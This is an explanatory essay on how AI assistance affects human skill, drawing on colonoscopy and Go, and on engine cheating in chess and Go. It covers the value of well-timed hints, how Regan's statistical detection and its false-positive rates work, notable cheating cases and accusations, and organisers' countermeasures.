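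Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such programs at the end of 2021. Afterwards, the doctors did some examinations with the program and some without it, depending on the date. The researchers compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the introduction with those from the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

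| | Examinations | With at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI, unassisted | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI, unassisted | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI, assisted | 734 | 25.3% |

The unassisted detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower than before. This fall matters because missed adenomas can become cancers.

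It is less clear that the program caused the fall. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the program, so anything else that changed that winter could be responsible. For example, the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 (648 + 734), and busier doctors may look less carefully. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture.

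The assisted examinations give another reason for caution. Doctors using the program found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier. If they had only lost unaided skill, the program might be expected to make up for at least most of the loss. The difference of 3.1 points is small enough to be chance, but it would also fit a change in patients or working conditions. It could also mean that doctors had become less careful even with the program switched on.

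Even if the program caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill in three months. They may have got used to waiting for a box to appear and paid less attention on days without the program. If so, their performance might recover after a few weeks of working unaided, whereas lost skill would take longer to rebuild. A convincing replication would randomly assign some doctors to work without the program throughout, keep the workload similar, and test everyone again after a period without AI. The Polish study is a serious warning about dependence but does not prove that it occurs.

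### Study after the task and help during it

Go professionals make every tournament decision alone and see the engine's evaluation afterwards. The Polish doctors saw the program's boxes while they were still searching. This difference in timing could explain why the players' unaided performance improved after they gained access to AI, while the doctors' got worse.

A player choosing a move must notice what is important in the position, think of possible moves, work out the replies and decide between the moves. When the engine later shows a better move, the player can find out which step went wrong. Someone who sees the engine's move first can skip all these steps and may play a better move, but has practised only copying it.

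People also tend to ask for help when they would learn most from doing without it. In *how go players disempower themselves to ai*, a Go teacher describes students at an online school who would get stuck on a difficult or annoying move in an ordinary practice game and glance at the engine on their other monitor. They told the teacher that they were still in control and could think and improve for themselves, but they were looking up the moves they most needed to practise.

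Experiments on memory support the idea that people should try to answer before seeing advice. In a 2006 study, the psychologists Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students read a passage and then either reread it or try to recall it. Five minutes later, the students who had reread it remembered more (81% against 75%), but after a week, those who had tried to recall it remembered more (56% against 42%). Practice that feels easier and gives better results at first can therefore lead people to remember less later.

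In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial of AI help during mathematics practice with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students. Some students used a chatbot based on GPT-4. They scored 48% higher in practice than students without AI, but 17% lower in a later exam without help. Another group used a version that gave hints designed by teachers and avoided stating the answer. They scored 127% higher in practice than students without AI and about the same in the exam.

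This is better evidence of causation than the colonoscopy study because the researchers assigned the help at random. But it concerns students who failed to learn something new, not experts who lost a skill they had, and the chatbot often made mistakes. The hints prevented the harm but didn't make students better than those who had practised alone.

Reviewing a game with an engine afterwards doesn't guarantee learning either. The Go teacher thinks that many people who review their games agree with the engine's answers but don't know what to play once they can't see them. A commenter disagrees, saying that a player who finishes a game alone and then compares each move with the engine's should learn more than one who plays with its help. Another replies that recognising a good move is much easier than finding one, just as following a proof is easier than constructing it. A player may therefore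 find the better move obvious in hindsight and still not choose differently next time.

Choi and colleagues found that professionals' unaided play improved, which fits the more hopeful view of the opening and the teacher's view of later play. But the improvement doesn't show whether reviewing one's own decisions works better than memorising the engine's, and there was no comparable group of professionals who trained with an engine running during their games.

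Doctors could also study afterwards by searching a recorded examination themselves and marking what they find before they see the program's boxes. This would let them practise without giving up the program's help during real examinations, where a missed adenoma could harm the patient.

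## Cheating with superhuman advice

Tournament rules let players study with an engine before a game and after it, but not while it is going on. As Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2020), in *Derived metrics for the game of Go*, put it, using an engine to find the best moves is analysis once the game is over and cheating before then. So a move is illegitimate because of where it came from, however good or bad it is. Shin Jin-seo broke no rule when he used a corner sequence he had learned from KataGo, because he brought it to the board in his memory. If somebody had signalled the same moves to him during the game, he would have been cheating, and the two game records would be identical. (Correspondence chess allows engines, so there the same help is legal.)

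This makes cheating hard to prove. Anyone can check how good a move was, but the record doesn't show how the player chose it. Statistics can show at most that the moves would be very surprising from a player who had no help.

### What one hint is worth

Before computers, people cheated at chess by getting advice from stronger players. A grandmaster could gain little that way, because few people were stronger and even they were often wrong. Now a free program on a phone plays better than the world champion, so any player can gain from its advice without knowing the reasons for its moves.

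*How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) measured the gain in a simulation. Two copies of Stockfish, both weakened to a rating of 1500, played each other, and a third copy at full strength could replace a limited number of White's moves. Each average below comes from a million games.

| Help for White | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.515 |
| One move at a random moment | 0.512 |
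| Five moves at random moments | 0.585 |
| One well-timed move | 0.705 |
| Two well-timed moves | 0.822 |

To time the help, the program stepped in only when

U ≥ V + θ

where U is how much the strong move would raise White's expected result, V is the most White could expect to gain by waiting for a later opportunity, and θ is a margin that Keren tuned. By the Elo formula, one well-timed move per game is worth about 140 rating points and two are worth about 255.

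People would probably gain less, because they are worse than engines at winning good positions. Keren compared the engine games with human games at the same rating and estimated that one well-timed move would raise a person's average score to about 0.63, a gain of about 85 points. This estimate is rough and applies to players who make many mistakes, and nobody has run the experiment with grandmasters.

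A single random hint was worth nothing in the simulation, so most of a hint's value depends on when it comes. A strong player may gain a lot just from being told that a position is critical. People solving chess puzzles know that there is something to find, but nobody tells them this during a game. Suppose that in one position a single move wins and every other move draws. A grandmaster might find the winning move 40% of the time in an ordinary game and 90% of the time after a signal that the position is critical. The signal raises the expected score from 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70 to 0.95. Carlsen has said that one or two such signals would make him almost unbeatable.

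The signal doesn't contain a move. The grandmaster works out the move alone and may be able to explain it perfectly, but has still cheated, because they learned from an outside source that there was something to look for.

### How Regan's test works

FIDE's main statistical test comes from Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo. It grew out of Regan and Haworth's (2011) method for rating players by the quality of their decisions instead of their results. The test estimates how often a player of a given rating should choose the engine's top-ranked move, and measures how far the player's actual rate differs from that estimate.

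Regan (2025), in *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained*, expects a player rated about 2100 to match Stockfish's first choice on about 50% of moves. The expected rate is 39% for a player rated 1400 and only 61% for one rated 2800. Even weak players match the engine quite often because some positions have a forced or obvious best move.

A quick screening test compares players with these averages. For a player who should match on half of 100 moves, the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. If the player matches on 65, the result is 15 moves, or three standard deviations, above expectation, which is a z-score of 3. An honest player would get a z-score of 3 or more in about one of every 741 tests.

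The screening test doesn't consider which positions the player had. The full test does this in several steps:

1. An engine evaluates the possible moves in every position.
2. A model uses these values and the player's rating to estimate the probability r that the player would choose the engine's favourite.
3. Adding up the r's gives the expected number of matches.
4. The test compares this with the actual number:

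z = (matches − Σ r) / √(Σ r(1 − r))

Suppose that 40 of the 100 positions were nearly forced, with r = 0.95, and the other 60 were difficult, with r = 0.30. The expected number of matches is 38 + 18 = 56, and the standard deviation is about 3.8. The same 65 matches now give z = 2.4 instead of 3. Regan reports that when a high screening score leads to a full test, the most common finding is that the player had easier choices than usual.

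Regan then lowers z by 10–15%, because moves in the same game aren't fully independent. The model uses no information about chess except the engine's values, according to *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation* (Regan, 2024). Regan fitted it to in-person games from 2010 to 2019 and checked it with millions of random trials.

### How many honest players does it flag?

An honest player would reach a z-score of 4 only once in about 31,600 tournaments. But FIDE's prize-giving events produce close to 100,000 individual tournament results a year, so a few honest players should reach that score every year, and it isn't conclusive evidence of cheating on its own.

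Regan (2022) estimates in *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* that between one in 5,000 and one in 10,000 players cheat in person, compared with one in 50 to one in 100 online. The table is calculated for 100,000 results, with assumed rates of one cheater in 10,000 in person and one in 50 online. For simplicity, it counts half of the cheaters as reaching each threshold, although fewer would reach the higher ones.

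| Threshold | Honest players flagged | Share of flagged players who are honest, in person | Share who are honest, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = 2 | about 2,250 | 99.8% | 69% |
| z = 3 | about 135 | 96% | 12% |
| z = 4 | about 3 | 39% | 0.3% |
| z = 5 | 0.03 | 0.6% | under 0.01% |

So a z-score of 4 is strong evidence against an online player but leaves serious doubt about someone who played at the board. Regan therefore wants a score of 5 before anyone judges an in-person player by statistics alone. A score of 2.5 can count if there is other evidence. About 620 honest results in 100,000 would reach 2.5, but hardly any of those players would also have a phone on them during the game.

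The shares also depend on how many cheaters the test catches. If only a tenth of them reached z = 4, the players flagged in person would include one cheater for every three honest players. Regan argues that a less sensitive test would also flag fewer honest players, so the odds would stay the same. That would be true if the test were too cautious about everyone, but not if it misses cheaters because they ask for help only occasionally.

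Outliers can also be plainly innocent. In 2023 Regan's screening gave a player rated in the 1400s a score equivalent to z = 5, the highest threshold in the table. The player had scored 4 points out of 9.

### Why occasional cheating escapes

Suppose an elite player who is expected to match the engine on 60% of moves plays nine games, with 30 moves in each that count for the test. The expected number of matches is 162, with a standard deviation of about 8. If the player gets one engine move in each game, that adds at most nine matches, and fewer if the player would have found some of the moves anyway. The z-score rises by no more than about 1.1, so the test has almost no chance of detecting the cheating. Yet in Keren's simulation, one good move per game was worth far more than the difference between Carlsen and his nearest rivals.

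A total also doesn't show in which positions the player matched the engine. Suppose an honest player matches it in 80% of easy positions and 20% of hard ones. Over 20 of each, that player would be expected to match 16 + 4 = 20 times. Someone who matches in 12 easy positions and 8 hard ones also has a total of 20, so z is 0 for both.

Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, therefore propose a measure that takes account of order:

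A = ½ Σ (cₜ₋₁qₜ − cₜqₜ₋₁)

c is how complicated the position is at move t, and q is how good the player's move is. A is positive if good moves tend to follow complicated positions, as they might if the player asks for help in difficult positions.

They also address the problem that officials who keep testing the same player will eventually get an alarming result by chance. Their method starts a running total at 1 and multiplies it after every game, by about 0.64 for an ordinary game and by almost 18 for one so unusual that an honest player would produce it once in a thousand games. It flags the player if the total reaches 100. If the model of the player's honest play is right, an honest player has at most a 1% chance of ever being flagged, however many games they play.

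In simulated matches of 40 games, the method detected everyone who had help with 20 of their 40 moves per game, 79% of those who had help with 12, 15% of those who had help with eight, and almost nobody who had help with five or fewer. These results probably overstate the method's accuracy, because Turk and Polson simulated both the honest players and the cheaters, and gave the cheaters the pattern that the method is designed to detect. Even so, it could not detect the one or two assisted moves per game that helped so much in Keren's simulation. A normal score on any of these tests is therefore weak evidence that a player is honest.

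### Honest players who look like engines

Players who study with engines come to choose more of the engine's moves without help, as Choi and colleagues found for Go professionals. Regan's screening normally ignores the first eight moves of each game because players know them by heart, but a chess grandmaster may have prepared the first 15 or 20. If the prepared moves after the eighth come from a private file, no database of earlier games will show that the player knew them.

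Ratings measure players against each other, so if everyone gets better, the average rating needn't change. A model fitted to games from the 2010s may then predict too low a match rate for today's players. Suppose it predicts 50%, but honest players with that rating now reach 52%. Over 270 moves, the extra 2 percentage points raise the average z-score by about 0.66, which makes an honest player about 13 times as likely to reach z = 4.

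Young players cause a similar problem because their ratings often lag behind their strength. Unless this is corrected for, a talented teenager who has improved could look like a cheater. The problem got much worse in the pandemic, when official ratings were frozen while children went on practising at home. Regan describes estimating their true strength as his most important scientific work of that period.

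### Signs of cheating in Go

In Go, Egri-Nagy and Törmänen measure the effect of each move:

effect = KataGo's forecast of the player's points lead after the move − its forecast before the move

In one online game between strong players who probably had no help, each lost an average of about 0.65 points per move. In another, where both players probably used an engine, the averages were 0.25 and 0.20. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen think even the world champion would struggle to play that well.

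They also look at how a player behaves once the game is nearly won. Many engines choose moves by their chance of winning, regardless of the margin. In one game, Black lost only 0.16 points per move until the winning chance reached 98%, then began to play loosely while the chance stayed that high. Another clue is taking the same few seconds over every move, whether it is obvious or very hard.

A professional studied four games in this way and judged that three involved cheating, but nobody confirmed it. There is better evidence from a real online tournament, where Egri-Nagy and Törmänen used these tools to catch a player, who then confessed. They still doubt that automatic detection will ever be safe. Earlier research on chess had found that such methods would label some historic games as cheating, even though they were played when nobody could have had an engine. In Go, playing like an engine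 has also become a weaker sign of cheating, because people have adopted many of the techniques that engines often use.

### Official findings

The strongest cases have rested on evidence beyond a player's moves. In 2020 the Korea Baduk Association, which governs professional Go in South Korea, suspended 13-year-old Kim Eun-ji for a year after she admitted using an AI program in an online game. She later became one of the strongest women in Go. In 2025 the Chinese Go Association banned Qin Siyue, a young professional, for eight years. It found that she had used AI during an in-person game at the 2024 national championships.

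In 2019, FIDE banned the chess grandmaster Igor Rausis for six years. Another grandmaster, Kirill Shevchenko, got a three-year ban with one year suspended, according to FIDE's *List of Decisions*. FIDE (2025) also revoked his grandmaster title in its final ruling. In both cases, officials had found a phone at the tournament.

In the dispute over Hans Niemann, nobody found anything similar. In September 2022 Niemann, a 19-year-old American grandmaster, beat Carlsen in a tournament in St. Louis. Carlsen withdrew the next day and later wrote that he believed Niemann had cheated more, and more recently, than Niemann had admitted. Niemann had admitted to cheating online when he was 12 and 16, but denied ever cheating at the board.

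Niemann's win over Carlsen wasn't very surprising. His rating was about 170 points lower, which gave him an expected score of 0.27, so he should have beaten Carlsen occasionally. Some commentators were suspicious because he explained his moves poorly afterwards. A player who copied an engine's move may have no reason to give, but honest experts often can't explain their best moves either.

Chess.com, the largest chess site, investigated Niemann's online games and concluded that he had probably cheated in more than 100, some of them for prize money (Front Office Sports, *Report Alleges Chess Grandmaster Cheated in Over 100 Games*). According to the Los Angeles Times' *A top expert on chess cheating explains how AI has transformed human play* (2022), Regan believed that Niemann had cheated in matches in 2015, 2017 and 2020. But Regan had seen no evidence of cheating since then, including in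 the win against Carlsen.

Time's *A Cheating Scandal Has Rocked the Chess World* reports that Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com and another player for $100 million and cited Regan's analysis in support. A judge dismissed the suit in June 2023, and the two sides settled that August. Chess.com let Niemann return but stood by its report, which had found no conclusive evidence that he cheated in person. Carlsen acknowledged that there was no conclusive evidence of cheating in their game and agreed to play Niemann again. FIDE later fined Carlsen €10,000 for leaving the tournament without a valid reason, but did not find him guilty of making a reckless accusation.

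Regan's result is weak evidence that Niemann played the game without help, because the test could have missed a few hints. But nobody has produced good evidence that Niemann did get help in that game. His earlier online cheating helps explain the suspicion, but it isn't good evidence that he cheated in this game.

### Accusations without proof

Vladimir Kramnik, the former world champion who helped test AlphaZero's concepts, has both made and faced such accusations. During his 2006 title match against Veselin Topalov, Topalov's manager published statistics meant to suggest that Kramnik was getting computer help. This was the first accusation Regan examined.

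In November 2023, Kramnik publicly suggested that Hikaru Nakamura's results were too good to be true. Nakamura, one of the world's best players, had scored 45.5 points in 46 online blitz games. Suppose he had a 90% chance of winning each game. The chance of winning at least 45 of any given 46 would then be

0.9⁴⁶ + 46 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁵ ≈ 0.048

or about one in 21. In 10,000 games there are 217 separate blocks of 46, so he should have about ten such streaks. With an 80% chance per game, the same calculation gives less than 0.1 streaks. The whole question is therefore how strong his opponents were and how many games he had played, and the streak alone doesn't answer it.

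Turk and Polson call this the prosecutor's fallacy, which mistakes the small chance that an honest player would get such a result for the chance that the player is honest. They report that Chess.com ran nearly 2,000 checks on Nakamura's games and found no cheating. Polson and his co-authors had earlier estimated the probability that Nakamura was honest at about 99.6%. That estimate depends on how common cheating is assumed to be, but the result held under a range of plausible assumptions.

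Kramnik also repeatedly and publicly accused David Navara, a Czech grandmaster, and Daniel Naroditsky, an American grandmaster known for his teaching and commentary, of cheating. Navara described the severe emotional effect on him, and Naroditsky spoke openly about the strain, according to World Chess. Naroditsky, who denied cheating, died in October 2025, aged 29.

FIDE announced its ethics commission's decision on 3 July 2026. The commission found Kramnik responsible for bullying and cyberbullying, psychological abuse, false or unjustified public accusations, and failure to cooperate with the investigation, among other things. It dismissed several other charges, including damage to FIDE's reputation. Kramnik received a two-year ban, with the second year suspended, and 12 months of unpaid service to the chess community. FIDE did not comment on the cause of Naroditsky's death when it announced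 the decision.

Kramnik rejected the decision and said that FIDE was punishing him for "raising legitimate concerns". Говорит Москва's *FIDE дисквалифицировала Владимира Крамника на два года* (2026) reports that he planned to appeal. The commission objected that he had publicly linked named people with cheating without proper checks, when FIDE has a confidential procedure for such suspicions. It did not rule on whether his statistical method works, because he had not fully disclosed it.

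That procedure protects players from accusations they can't disprove. A normal test result won't clear an accused player, because the test can miss occasional help, so accusers can keep a suspicion alive indefinitely. This is a reason to report suspicions to somebody who can look for evidence beyond the moves. Keeping quiet about them would also help real cheaters.

### What organisers have changed

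At in-person games, organisers now try to keep advice from reaching players rather than detect it afterwards. FIDE's rules forbid players to have a phone or other unapproved electronic device with them during a game, and a player found with one normally loses. Arbiters may search players, and leading tournaments use scanners. After Carlsen withdrew in St. Louis, the organisers also delayed the broadcast of the moves by 15 minutes. With this delay, a player has usually had to move by the time anyone outside the hall sees the position. But it doesn't stop people inside the hall from passing on advice, and online spectators can't watch the game live.

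Online sites can't search players, so they rely more on detection. The *Fair Play Update* (2025) for November reports that Chess.com closed 126,000 accounts that month, including 16 belonging to players with a title such as grandmaster. The *Fair Play Update* (2026) for January reports 152,000 closures, or 0.52% of active users, and the March *Fair Play Update* (2026) reports 130,000, including 18 titled players. These figures count the company's own decisions, so they don't show how many cheaters it missed or honest players it banned. Algorithms make about 90% of the closures, according to Chess.com's *Titled Review Process Explained*. If 1% of January's closures were mistakes, that would be about 1,500 wrongful closures.

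The site can combine the quality of a player's moves with other evidence, such as clicks, the timing of moves and switches between windows. If two kinds of evidence are independent and deserve equal weight, Regan combines them as

z = (z₁ + z₂) / √2

Two scores of 3.5 combine to give 4.95. Either alone would leave some doubt, but together they are strong evidence if they are independent.

Unusually good results are a poor substitute for such evidence. *Fair Play Team Estimates Cheating Rate In Titled Tuesday* gives figures for a year of Chess.com's weekly prize event for titled players. Of the 674 players who did better than expected at least once, the site later banned 3.6% for cheating in the event, compared with 0.7% of the 3,666 who never did. But those percentages are about 24 people in the first group and 26 in the second, so about half of the players the site caught had never done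 better than expected. The other 96% of the first group were not banned for cheating in the event.

In September 2025 Chess.com made its monitoring software, Proctor, compulsory for everyone in prize events. The company reports far fewer cheating cases in these events since then, and nearly all the titled players it banned in November had broken the rules in ordinary games. The company hasn't published enough to show how much of the fall comes from less cheating and how much from cheating that Proctor doesn't detect.

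Brilliant play has become more suspicious. If a person had played move 37 in an online game in 2026, many opponents would have reported it. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen list several unintuitive but correct moves in one game as a reason for suspicion, but a player who has learned to find such moves by studying with an engine will also play more of them. Monitoring can help that player because a recording, unlike the game record, provides evidence of where the moves came from.
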